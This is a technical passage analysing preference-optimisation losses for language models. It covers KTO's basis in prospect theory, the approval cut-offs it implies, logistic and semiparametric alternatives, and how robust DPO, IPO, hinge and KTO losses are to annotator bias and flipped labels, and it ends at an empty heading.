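KTO learns from approval labels on single answers, so its choice model has to give the probability that a person approves of an answer. KTO's derivation from prospect theory doesn't include such a model, so we have to infer its assumptions about the labeler from the finished loss.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992 to explain why people don't always choose the gamble with the highest average payout. In the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, often what they already have. They are less sensitive to changes farther from that point, so the step from $0 to $100 matters more than the step from $1,000 to $1,100. Losses affect them more than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. People also treat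 small chances of extreme outcomes as larger than they are, which the theory models with a separate probability-weighting function.

The 1992 value function for an outcome x and a reference point x₀ is

v(x) = (x − x₀)^α for gains

v(x) = −λ (x₀ − x)^α for losses

The median person in the original experiments had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. For that person, a $100 gain has a value of 57.5 and a $100 loss has a value of −129.5. Doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84. Leaving probability weighting aside, the median person would risk $100 on a fair coin toss only if they could win at least about $251.

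Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, use the example of a gamble that wins $100 with probability 80% and loses $100 with probability 20%. On average it pays $60. The value function alone makes it worth about $30 to the median person. The weighting function, which turns a probability p into

p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

lowers this much further. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these, the 80% chance of winning counts as 61% and the 20% chance of losing counts as 26%, and the gamble is worth about $2.

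### What KTO keeps of it

| | Prospect theory (1992) | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | an amount of money | the answer's score, log(π/π_ref) |
| Reference point | often current wealth | z₀, an estimated KL divergence |
| Shape | power function, exponent 0.88 | logistic curve, steepness β |
| Loss aversion | multiplies losses by 2.25 | weights λ_D and λ_U on the labels, both 1 by default |
| Probability weighting | yes | none |

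The most radical change is to the outcome. A person receives money, whereas the score measures how much more probable training has made an answer, which a reader cannot tell from the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify the change by arguing that β times the score equals the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, once the policy has reached RLHF's optimum, but the policy has not reached that optimum during training. They also concede that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text.

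KTO replaces the 1992 power function with the logistic curve because the exponent made training numerically unstable. Both curves flatten away from the reference point, but the logistic curve does so far more. With β = 0.1, doubling a gain from 50 to 100 adds only about 1% to its value, measured from the value at the reference point, whereas the power function would add 84%.

In principle, z₀ is the average score of the policy's own answers, so an answer counts as a gain if it scores above that average. Sampling enough answers to compute this would be slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the resulting log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. It uses the result for every example in the batch. Training treats z₀ as a constant, so the policy can't lower its loss by moving the reference point.

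Loss aversion means something different in KTO than in prospect theory, where the factor of 2.25 applies to outcomes below the reference point. KTO applies the weight λ_U to an answer that somebody disapproved of, whether its score is above or below z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues reason that the two conditions coincide at the end of training, when every approved answer is above z₀ and every disapproved one is below. That can't happen if people disagree about an answer, because the same answer then has both labels.

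KTO's default weights contain no loss aversion. When the numbers of approved and disapproved examples differ, "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends giving the approved examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the disapproved ones, on the grounds that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. This range leans towards the opposite of loss aversion.

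Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs if it takes a score relative to the reference policy, subtracts a reference point and applies a non-decreasing function. DPO belongs, with the rejected answer's score as its reference point. They exclude the original SLiC because its loss doesn't stay constant when the trained and reference policies are equal. The later hinge loss on log-ratios fits their definition, although it is no more based on psychology than the original. Membership requires neither diminishing sensitivity nor loss aversion, so it is weak evidence that a loss models people.

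### A cut-off for approval

Suppose a share q of annotators approves of an answer, and write u for β(z − z₀). The average loss on that answer is

qλ_D [1 − σ(u)] + (1 − q)λ_U σ(u)

which rearranges to

qλ_D − [qλ_D − (1 − q)λ_U] σ(u)

Only σ(u) changes during training. If the expression in square brackets is positive, the loss falls for as long as the score rises. If it is negative, the loss falls for as long as the score drops. The answer's score therefore goes up without limit when

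q > λ_U / (λ_U + λ_D)

and down without limit when q is below this cut-off. (The real limits are a probability of one and a probability of zero.) With equal weights the cut-off is 50%. With λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 2.25, the median for money, it is 69%.

The table gives the value of u at which the loss is lowest, with the logarithmic loss −log σ for comparison.

| Annotators who approve | KTO, weights 1 and 1 | KTO, weights 1 and 2.25 | −log σ |
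|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −∞ | −∞ | −1.39 |
| 51% | +∞ | −∞ | 0.04 |
| 60% | +∞ | −∞ | 0.41 |
| 80% | +∞ | +∞ | 1.39 |
| 99% | +∞ | +∞ | 4.60 |

KTO's formula contains a logistic function, but its best-fit curve is a step. That curve describes annotators who all approve of an answer above the reference point and all disapprove of one below it. Like the hinge loss, KTO has the same target for a 51% majority as for a 99% one, but it does not stop at a margin as the hinge loss does.

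The cut-off makes more sense as a rule for the developer than as a description of annotators. If an answer is worth 1 when it pleases a reader and −2.25 when it displeases one, then showing it is worthwhile only if more than 69% of readers like it. KTO carries out this utility calculation correctly, but the calculation is not a model of how annotators produced the labels.

KTO also fails the likelihood test. With equal weights, the exponentials of minus the two losses sum to 1.21 at the reference point and approach 1.37 far from it. Rescaling the loss doesn't help, because for any positive multiple the sum is larger far from the reference point than at it.

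Econometrics has a closely related method. Manski's maximum score estimator maximises the number of correct predictions, which jumps whenever a prediction changes sign. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), these jumps make the estimator converge slowly. Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, replaced each jump with a smooth curve. He told Lee (2024) in *The ET Interview* that smoothing gives faster convergence and a normal limiting distribution but requires stronger smoothness conditions than Manski's.

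KTO with equal weights is a smoothed count of the same kind. As β grows, its loss on a record approaches 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Horowitz's curve gets steeper as the sample grows, so in the limit the smoothed count becomes an exact one, but KTO's β stays fixed however much data there is. This makes no difference for an answer whose score can be set independently of the others, since any β gives the same cut-off. It can matter when answers share parameters or compete for probability, because minimizing a smoothed count can then mean accepting a few wrong signs in exchange for larger scores elsewhere.

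### What the reference point does

The slope of the average loss with respect to the score is

−β [qλ_D − (1 − q)λ_U] σ(u)(1 − σ(u))

The reference point z₀ appears only in the last two factors. Their product is always positive, so moving z₀ changes the size of the update but not whether training raises or lowers the answer's probability. The update is largest when the score equals z₀. With β = 0.1, an answer whose score is 50 away from z₀ gets about 3% of the maximum.

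An approved answer that the policy has made very improbable therefore has almost no effect on KTO training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as helpful if the label is a mistake, but harmful if the example is correct and hard to learn. With the logarithmic loss, the push on an approved answer instead keeps growing towards a maximum as the score falls.

So far we have considered each answer on its own, but the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must sum to one. The size of a majority therefore affects the result of KTO training when every available answer passes the 50% cut-off. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a and b, which appear equally often in the data, and 80% of annotators approve of a while 60% approve of b. Both pass the cut-off, but their probabilities can't both rise. With equal weights and β = 0.1, training settles where the policy produces a about 75% of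 the time. Approvals exceed disapprovals by 60 percentage points for a and 20 points for b, and the probabilities end up in roughly the same 3 to 1 ratio.

The reference policy hardly affects this result. If the reference policy made b ten times as probable as a, the trained policy would still produce a about 75% of the time, whereas DPO's optimum would keep that factor of ten in the odds of b to a. KTO has no separate penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Drift is limited only because the gradient shrinks as scores move away from z₀, and in this example they don't move far enough for that to matter.

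### The logistic alternative

A developer who assumes that the probability of approval is a logistic function of u would use the negative log-likelihood as the loss, which is −log σ(u) for an approved answer and −log σ(−u) for a disapproved one. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes this loss with a different reference point in place of z₀. It is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, with β times the policy's score as the log-odds.

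If an annotator judges a and b independently by the logistic rule and approves of exactly one of them, the odds that it is a are e^(β(z(a) − z(b))), because the reference point cancels. These are the Bradley–Terry odds, so approval labels and comparisons would both depend on the same scores.

Jung and colleagues also connect the two by proving that the classifier's total loss on a chosen and a rejected answer is always larger than DPO's loss on the pair. They conclude that training the classifier implicitly minimises the DPO loss, but an upper bound can have its minimum in a different place, and this one does when people disagree. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer a to answer b. Splitting the comparisons into separate labels gives answer a 80% approval and answer b 20%. If the scores can take any value, the classifier's best log-odds are 1.39 and −1.39, a gap of 2.77, while DPO's best gap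 is 1.39.

To tighten the bound, they also set the reference point halfway between the average reward of approved answers and that of disapproved ones. For a chosen answer with a reward of 2 and a rejected one with a reward of 1, DPO's loss is 0.31. The classifier's loss is 1.44 with a reference point of zero and 0.95 with a reference point of 1.5. In their experiments on paired data, the classifier without this shift did worse than DPO, and the shift improved it for both models and both datasets they tried.

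(Their summary of KTO contains a formula that switches between two cases by the sign of the gain. Read literally, it would reward moving any answer away from the reference point in either direction. KTO's actual loss switches by the label.)

### KTO's ablations

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested the logarithmic loss, as one of several changes to KTO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass through UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. The last column gives the best-fit curve of each version.

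| Version | GSM8K | BBH | Approval curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | cut-off at 50% |
| z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | cut-off at 50% |
| Linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | cut-off at 50% |
| −log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | logistic |
| λ_D = 0.5, λ_U = 1 | 47.0 | 30.5 | cut-off at 67% |

Standard KTO beats the −log σ version by 11 points on GSM8K and 9 on BBH, but this doesn't show that the cut-off is responsible, because the linear version has the same cut-off and collapses on BBH. The linear version's push never fades, so training can keep lowering the log-probability of disapproved answers indefinitely. The choice model can't be the only reason standard KTO works in this table, since two other versions share it and do worse.

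The result for −log σ is also less general than it looks. On TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, the logarithmic loss scored 36.6 and standard KTO 31.2. Jung and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on a set of dialogues from Anthropic and found that the logarithmic loss with their shifted reference point beat DPO, whereas KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement. The reference point may explain these results. In the logistic model, it is part of the prediction, since the best score for an answer is z₀ plus the log-odds of approval divided by β. A badly placed z₀ therefore shifts the target of every answer, whereas KTO's cut-off doesn't depend on z₀.

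The weights in the last row come closest to human loss aversion, counting disapproval twice as much as approval. The model trained with them scores lower than the model trained with equal weights on both benchmarks, and on BBH it scores much lower than the model before preference training. These results provide little evidence about people, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback and neither benchmark measures whether a reader is pleased.

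### Strict and lenient annotators

An approval label depends on how good the answer is and how strict the annotator is. In a comparison, the annotator's strictness cancels out because the same person judges both answers by the same standard.

Suppose approval follows the logistic curve, and annotators approve of answer a 80% of the time and answer b 60% of the time. Suppose they then become stricter about this one prompt, perhaps because it asks for medical advice, and both log-odds fall by 2. Approval drops to 35% for a and 17% for b. The log-odds still differ by 0.98, so Bradley–Terry annotators prefer a 73% of the time in both cases, and DPO would learn the same thing from either group. KTO with equal weights would push the probabilities of both answers up in the first case and down in the second.

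Lowering the probability of both answers can favour the worse one, b. If a and b are the only possible answers, and the reference policy makes b more than 2.2 times as probable as a, KTO's first update raises b's probability, because pushing down the rarer answer changes the ratio between them more than pushing down the common one. The effect grows as a becomes rarer, until b has nearly all the probability. In a real language model, probability can also move to other answers, but the labels on a and b give no information about which of those are good.

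Ethayarajh and colleagues analyze this kind of shift in their Theorem 4.2. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the best RLHF policy and the Bradley–Terry preferences unchanged, but it changes how much people value the answers if the reference point stays fixed. They conclude that preferences alone can't reveal these values, and suggest that this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. The theorem is correct, but it also counts against approval labels, because they depend on a constant that has no effect on which policy is best.

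The weights λ_D and λ_U can correct for annotators who are equally strict on every prompt. If the weights give approved and disapproved examples equal total weight, the cut-off becomes the average approval rate in the dataset. KTO then raises the probability of an answer that is approved more often than average, however harsh the annotators were overall. With one approved example for every ten disapproved ones, the recommended weights put the cut-off between 6% and 9%. The weights can't correct for differences between prompts, because all prompts share one cut-off.

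Jung and colleagues offer a remedy for those. They imagine a model that writes well and programs badly, so that most thumbs-up labels come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down labels from programming prompts. A small classifier estimates how likely each prompt is to come from the approved set, and training uses that estimate to reweight the disapproved examples. If the estimate is accurate, approvals and disapprovals carry equal total weight for each prompt. Used with KTO's loss, this would move the cut-off to each prompt's average approval rate. The drawback is that the labels then indicate only which answers are better than others for the same prompt, which is what comparisons would have recorded.

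Reweighting prompts doesn't correct for differences between annotators. If lenient people label one model's answers and strict people label another's, the first model's answers look better.

Sometimes a negative label doesn't express disapproval. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, adapt a model to one user by treating that user's past writing as approved and other users' writing as disapproved. They point out that this penalises whatever the users have in common, such as knowing how to write a headline. A feature equally common in everyone's writing would get 50% approval if the two sets were the same size. The other users' set is usually much larger, so with equal weights the feature falls below the cut-off and training pushes it down. Their method estimates how much of the "disapproved" writing the target user would share, and subtracts that part's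 contribution from the loss.

### Splitting pairs into good and bad answers

When developers split comparisons into single labels for KTO, an answer's approval share q becomes its average win rate. In the table of four answers from Azar and colleagues, with all six pairs equally common, the shares are:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive labels | 49.7% | 33.7% | 41.7% | 75% |

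(These differ slightly from the earlier win rates because they no longer include comparisons of an answer with itself.) With equal weights, only y4 passes the cut-off. KTO raises its probability and lowers those of the other three, and if training could run to the end, the policy would produce only y4. This is the right favourite, and the cycle among the other answers doesn't stop KTO from finding it.

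The rest of the ranking depends on the choice of weights, which has nothing to do with the annotators. Splitting pairs always produces equal numbers of positive and negative labels, so the recommended range for the weights puts the cut-off anywhere between 40% and 50%. At 40%, KTO also raises y1 and y3, treating them as good answers.

KTO's result also depends on which other responses are in the pool. With five copies of y2 in the pool and all pairs of distinct entries equally common, y1 wins 78% of its comparisons and y4 wins 75%. DPO and IPO would both rank y1 first. Both responses pass KTO's cut-off, and KTO gives y1 a slightly stronger push when their scores are equal, even though three quarters of annotators prefer y4.

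Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO's success doesn't depend on paired data. KTO still worked well when they discarded up to 90% of the chosen answers in one test, and when they kept only one answer for each prompt in another. These tests show that the loss doesn't need both answers to a prompt, but not how well it would work with real thumbs-up labels, because every label came from a person or GPT-4 comparing the answer with another.

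### How well loss aversion holds up

Later research supports loss aversion on average, with a somewhat smaller factor than 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. The blog Healthcare Economist (2024) compares this with two earlier meta-analyses, one covering 17 studies of financial lotteries and the other 33 studies of choices between brands. If developers took KTO's weights from these figures, they would get the following cut-offs:

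| Source of λ | λ | KTO's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Financial lotteries | 1.31 | 57% |
| Brand choice, basic model | 1.49 | 60% |
| Brand choice, enhanced model | 1.73 | 63% |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | 66% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 69% |

An answer that 62% of people approve of would rise under two of these settings and fall under the other three.

A single λ also hides large differences between people. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,524 participants in total. About three quarters were loss-averse, and about a quarter were gain-seeking, meaning that gains mattered more to them than equal losses. The paper cites other work that found up to 59% of the general population to be gain-seeking. A gain-seeking reader has a λ below 1, which would put KTO's cut-off below 50%.

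The same experiments also tested whether people use what they expect to earn as their reference point. In one experiment, people chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would get a fixed payment, and the experimenters varied whether this was likely to be $20 or nothing. If people compare their earnings with what they expected, a higher expected payment should change how much they choose to work, in opposite directions for loss-averse and gain-seeking people. The responses differed by type, largely as predicted, although in one of the two experiments the gain-seeking group moved in the same direction as the others.

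Campos-Mercade and colleagues take this as strong evidence that expectations help set the reference point, though they allow that other things matter too. This gives some support to KTO's use of an average over the policy's own answers as its reference point, since a regular user of a model might come to expect its usual quality. But users would base that expectation on the quality of the text they had read, whereas z₀ is an average of log-ratios, mostly for answers that don't match their prompts.

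All of this evidence concerns money, goods and work. No published study appears to have measured loss aversion in people's judgements of text. The nearest experiments compare training losses. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to image generators and found that the logistic value function worked better than a concave or a convex one. They say that, apart from the reference point, it is unclear whether the theory's assumptions about people apply. Their result has the same limitation as KTO's ablations, because a curve can train a model well without describing the people who labelled the images. They also counted an image as desirable if anyone had preferred it at least once, a much weaker standard than majority approval.

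Some evidence on single-answer ratings comes from language models acting as judges. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate answers one at a time. Two of the stronger judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the chosen answer above the rejected one in 50% of pairs and tied them in another 42%. If a rating of 6 out of 10 counted as approval, KTO would receive positive labels for most good and bad answers, and with equal weights its loss would favor making both more likely. These results don't show whether human raters are as generous, but a developer can check the approval rate before choosing the weights.

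### Putting probability weighting back

KTO leaves out probability weighting on the grounds that people never see the full distribution of a model's answers. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, two of whom also worked on KTO, restore it in *Humanline*. They accept that nobody can measure how people perceive the probabilities of so many possible texts, so they assume that the distortion has the same shape as in choices about money.

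The method in *Humanline* starts from rejection sampling, which discards some samples from one distribution so that the rest follow another. Let r be the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and let M be the largest value r can take. Standard rejection sampling imitates the policy by drawing tokens from the reference model and keeping each with probability r/M. *Humanline* instead keeps each with probability (r/M)^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.61, a token whose ratio is a tenth of the maximum is kept 25% of the time instead of 10%.

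The tokens that survive follow a blend of the two models, proportional to π_ref^(1−γ) × π^γ. Compared with the policy, the blend gives more weight to tokens that the policy has made less likely and less weight to those it has made much more likely. Even this idealised rule therefore reproduces only part of the 1992 theory, in which people give extra weight to small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes.

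The main experiments use a simpler version. Before a token's ratio enters the loss, *clipping* limits it to between 0.22 and 4.48, and tokens whose ratios fall outside that range have no effect on the update. *Syncing* replaces the reference model every few steps with a recent copy of the policy. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO, two popular reinforcement-learning algorithms, which engineers had introduced to keep training stable, is a limiting case of their sampling rule.

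They tested the method on the gap between offline training, which uses a fixed dataset, and online training, which uses fresh answers from the current policy. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to follow instructions, the online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. With syncing and clipping, the offline versions caught up. On mathematics problems, a smaller model trained with the modified GRPO reached 59.3% accuracy, the same as with fully online training, while collecting new answers 64 times less often.

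These results are useful, but most of the improvement came from syncing, which moves the reference point and doesn't distort probabilities. Without syncing, the modified method did as badly as ordinary offline training. Clipping, which limits extreme ratios, closed the rest of the gap. The experiments never measure what readers perceive, and clipping could help for the reason engineers first gave, whether or not readers misjudge probabilities.

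Syncing also changes how the annotators' votes affect training. If 80% prefer a to b, DPO with β = 1 and a fixed reference policy increases the gap to 1.39 and stops there. When the reference model is updated to match the policy, the measured gap returns to nearly zero, and DPO increases it towards 1.39 again. The same happens with a 51% majority, only more slowly. After enough rounds on the same records, the size of the majority affects how fast the policy moves, but where it ends up depends only on which response the majority prefers, as with KTO's cut-off.

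## Annotators with another response curve or a rate of mistakes

Annotators are unlikely to follow the logistic curve, the hinge's staircase or IPO's straight line exactly. Even if they all judge answers on one scale of quality, they may respond to differences along some other curve, or they may follow the assumed curve but sometimes record the wrong choice by mistake. A true ranking exists in both cases, so we can work out how much of it each loss recovers.

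### Bradley–Terry annotators and the other losses

Suppose annotators follow Bradley–Terry and compare three evenly spaced answers. They prefer a to b 80% of the time and b to c 80% of the time, and therefore a to c 94.1% of the time. With all answers and pairs equally common, IPO and the hinge give:

| Choice | Annotators | IPO's line | Hinge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 80% | 74.7% | δ |
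| b over c | 80% | 74.7% | δ |
| a over c | 94.1% | 99.4% | 2δ |

If developers split the pairs into single labels for KTO, 87% of a's labels are positive, 50% of b's and 13% of c's. With equal weights, KTO raises a's probability and lowers c's, while b's positive and negative labels cancel out. But the probabilities must sum to one, so b's probability eventually shrinks as a's grows.

IPO and the hinge loss both keep the right order and the even spacing. Only the size of the step is wrong, and developers can change that with τ or δ. The example is an easy case, though, because the spacing was even to begin with.

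Now let a be only slightly better than b, and both much better than c. Annotators prefer a to b 55% of the time, b to c 95% and a to c 95.9%. The table shows the trained policies for a uniform reference policy. I set β, τ and δ so that the DPO, IPO and hinge policies each have a KL divergence of 0.32 from the reference.

| Loss | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (β = 1) | 54% | 44% | 2% |
| IPO (τ = 0.15) | 55% | 43% | 2% |
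| Hinge (δ = 1.12) | 70% | 23% | 7% |

IPO's curve is wrong for these annotators, but a suitable τ almost fully corrects for this. No value of δ does the same for the hinge, which puts b as far below a as it puts c below b. Much of the hinge's drift comes from moving probability from b to a, which gains little, and the bad answer, c, is left three times as common. Raising δ to 1.8 would bring c down to DPO's level, but the drift would nearly double. KTO with β = 0.1 would end near 56% for a and 44% for b, with c still falling towards zero.

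So a wrong curve is less likely to change the order of the answers than the distances between them, and those distances determine how far each answer's probability moves from the reference policy. When every pair is equally common, DPO and IPO keep the true order for any rising curve, because the better of two answers wins more often against every competitor. The hinge loss can still tie two answers, as it did with majorities of 60%, 70% and 78%.

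Uneven coverage removes this protection. In the earlier case of four answers compared in only three pairs, DPO put a first and IPO put d first. IPO's choice is correct if the annotators' response curve is a straight line, and DPO's is correct if the curve is Bradley–Terry.

### Leaving the curve unknown

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows when an unknown curve can be learned from the data. He looks for the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed limit on drift. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change that policy, so only the relative sizes of the reward differences between answers matter.

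When the response curve is unknown, choice shares determine each gap only up to an increasing transformation. But the gap between answers A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the gaps between answers to the same prompt vary enough, only multiplication by a constant preserves all such sums. That leaves the constant unknown, but the policy can still be recovered from the sizes of the majorities, though usually not from their directions alone.

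Kallus turns this into three training methods. The first refits a rising curve of any shape as the policy changes. The second estimates the choice share at each gap by averaging over records with similar gaps. The third compares records with one another, in practice by applying DPO's logistic loss to the sum of two records' gaps.

Kallus simulates annotators who choose among 10 answers. Their response curve is the average of two logistic curves shifted by equal amounts in opposite directions. At the largest shift, 1.5, they prefer the better answer 56% of the time when the reward gap is 1, 75% when the gap is 1.5 and 94% when it is 2. Each run used 1,000 comparisons, and he repeated it 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As the shift grew, DPO got steadily worse. The method that sums gaps held up at small shifts but got worse at larger ones. The method that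 averages over similar gaps did best throughout.

Kallus got similar results when he trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model on 5,000 prompts, using a reward model's scores as the true rewards. DPO again got worse as the curve moved away from the logistic. In this test, the method that sums gaps was more stable than the two that estimate the curve. He ran each setting only four times and asks readers to take the results qualitatively.

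Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating the response curve. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, runs the old and new policies, and collects votes on which behaved better. It then moves the parameters along the change or against it, depending on the majority vote. Like the hinge, it uses only which side the majority prefers. But it compares whole policies and collects new votes after each step, so it never has to fit several fixed gaps at once.

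They tested it on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The simulated annotator followed either a logistic curve or a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. Online DPO, ZPG (their own earlier method) and a reward model trained with reinforcement learning all assumed the logistic curve. The table gives average returns over 50 runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
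|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper when the annotator's curve changed, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. Zhang and Ying attribute the losses to the mismatch. The mismatch can't be the only cause, because the evolution strategy assumes no curve and still lost 414 points on Hopper. Changing the curve also changes how informative the answers are.

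ZPG uses the assumed curve to convert votes into a difference in reward, but each update in these experiments used a single pair of trajectories. If each pair got only one yes-or-no answer, the conversion could produce only two values, equal in size and opposite in sign. ZPG would then take the same steps whichever curve the annotator followed, so a wrong curve couldn't explain its drop.

Neither Kallus nor Zhang and Ying tested SLiC, IPO or KTO, although each experiment simulated annotators who suit one of these losses and showed that DPO does badly with them. The clipped line is the curve that IPO implies, and Kallus's most extreme curve is a smoothed version of the hinge's staircase.

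### A fixed share of flipped labels

Now suppose that annotators follow the right curve but a share e of the labels is flipped at random, whatever the answers are. A true preference p appears in the data as

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

With e = 20%, every majority shrinks to 0.6 times its distance from an even split. The table shows the best gaps for a single pair, with β = 1 and τ = ¼:

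| True preference | Recorded | DPO, before and after | IPO, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41, 0.24 | 0.40, 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39, 0.75 | 1.20, 0.72 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60, 1.35 | 1.96, 1.18 |

IPO's gaps all shrink by the same factor, 0.6. This holds with many answers, and even with cyclic preferences, because differences in average win rate shrink by the same factor. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for the shrinkage by multiplying τ by 0.6. DPO's gaps shrink unevenly, and the gaps for the strongest preferences shrink the most.

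*Provably Robust DPO* gives a correction that works for any loss on pairs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) replace f(s) with

[(1 − e) f(s) − e f(−s)] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. For IPO, the correction divides the margin by 1 − 2e, which is the same as the change to τ. For the hinge, the correction makes the loss on a record keep falling after the gap passes δ, so if a pair has only one judgement, the corrected hinge pushes the two answers apart without limit.

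A more obvious correction is to include the flips in the choice model, which gives the loss −log[(1 − e)σ(βs) + eσ(−βs)]. For a single pair, this loss has its minimum in the right place, which is all that training needs, although Chowdhury and colleagues reject it as biased because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. Weng, He and Zhou (2026) prove in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that this kind of loss comes close to the best possible error rate when labels are deliberately flipped to protect annotators' privacy. They also analyse a squared loss with labels multiplied by 1/(1 − 2e), which is the same as the IPO correction.

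Another remedy, conservative DPO, averages the loss over both possible labels with weights 1 − e and e. This shrinks the gaps a second time. With 20% flips, plain DPO fits an 80% preference with a gap of 0.75, while conservative DPO fits it with a gap of 0.44.

Flip rates below one half leave the hinge loss's target for a single pair unchanged, but they can distort the scores when there are several answers. In the evenly spaced example, minimising the hinge loss puts a one margin, δ, above b and b one margin above c. Once the flip rate passes 26%, so many records appear to favour c over a that the best gap between those two falls from 2δ to δ. The loss is then the same wherever b lies from a to c, so it no longer determines b's position, even though the majority preference in each pair is unchanged.

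In KTO, the effect of flipped labels depends on the weights given to approvals and disapprovals. With equal weights, the cut-off is a 50% approval rate, which flips leave unchanged, so no answer crosses it. With weights of 1 for approvals and 2.25 for disapprovals, the cut-off is 69%. A 20% flip rate then turns 75% approval into 65%, and KTO pushes down an answer it should have pushed up. Weights of 1 and 1.6 would correct this. Weights that give approvals and disapprovals equal total weight adjust automatically, because flips change the average approval rate in the same way as each answer's own rate.

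Approval errors may also run mostly in one direction. If 30% of approvals are recorded as disapprovals and no disapprovals are recorded as approvals, an answer that 65% of people approve of gets only 46% positive labels. KTO then lowers that answer's probability even with equal weights.

### Symmetric losses

A loss is *symmetric* in the sense used for noisy labels if f(s) + f(−s) equals a constant K. (This is a different property from the symmetry of a proper loss.) With a flip rate of e, the average loss on a record is

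(1 − e) f(s) + e f(−s) = (1 − 2e) f(s) + eK

The flips scale the loss and add a constant, so they don't move its minimum. This holds for any set of scores, including scores that have to satisfy many pairs at once.

The sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(s), is symmetric because its values at s and −s add to a constant, K = 1. KTO's loss is also symmetric for approval labels when its weights are equal, so flips don't change its results there. The hinge's two values add to 2δ inside the margin and to more outside it, so it can withstand flips on a single pair but still misplace b when a and c are two margins apart. IPO's two values add to 2s² plus a constant, so flips act as an extra penalty on large gaps. DPO's sum also grows with the gap.

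A loss that recovers the size of a majority can't be immune to flips, because flips change that size in the observed labels. Symmetric losses can be immune because they don't recover the size. For a single pair, the sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite gap in the majority's direction, whatever the majority's size.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a guarantee from this. If true majorities agree with the true rewards and the flip rate is below one half, the policy that minimises a symmetric loss earns a higher average reward than the reference policy. The proof assumes that one set of scores can minimise the loss on every pair at once, which is harmless for the sigmoid loss but often false for the hinge. The guarantee does not bound how far the resulting policy is from the best one.

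The paper also lets the error rate depend on whether the better answer is listed first or second, and argues that this is equivalent to a single average flip rate. That is right if the order of the answers is random, but it fails in the paper's motivating example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers whatever their quality. Suppose that without this bias 60% of votes would go to an older model's answer, listed second, and that 40% of those votes are wrongly recorded for GPT-4's. GPT-4's answer then gets 40% + 24% = 64% of the recorded votes. Both error rates, 0% and 40%, are within the range the theorem allows, but the majority has reversed, so a symmetric loss learns to prefer GPT-4's answer.

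### Experiments with flipped labels

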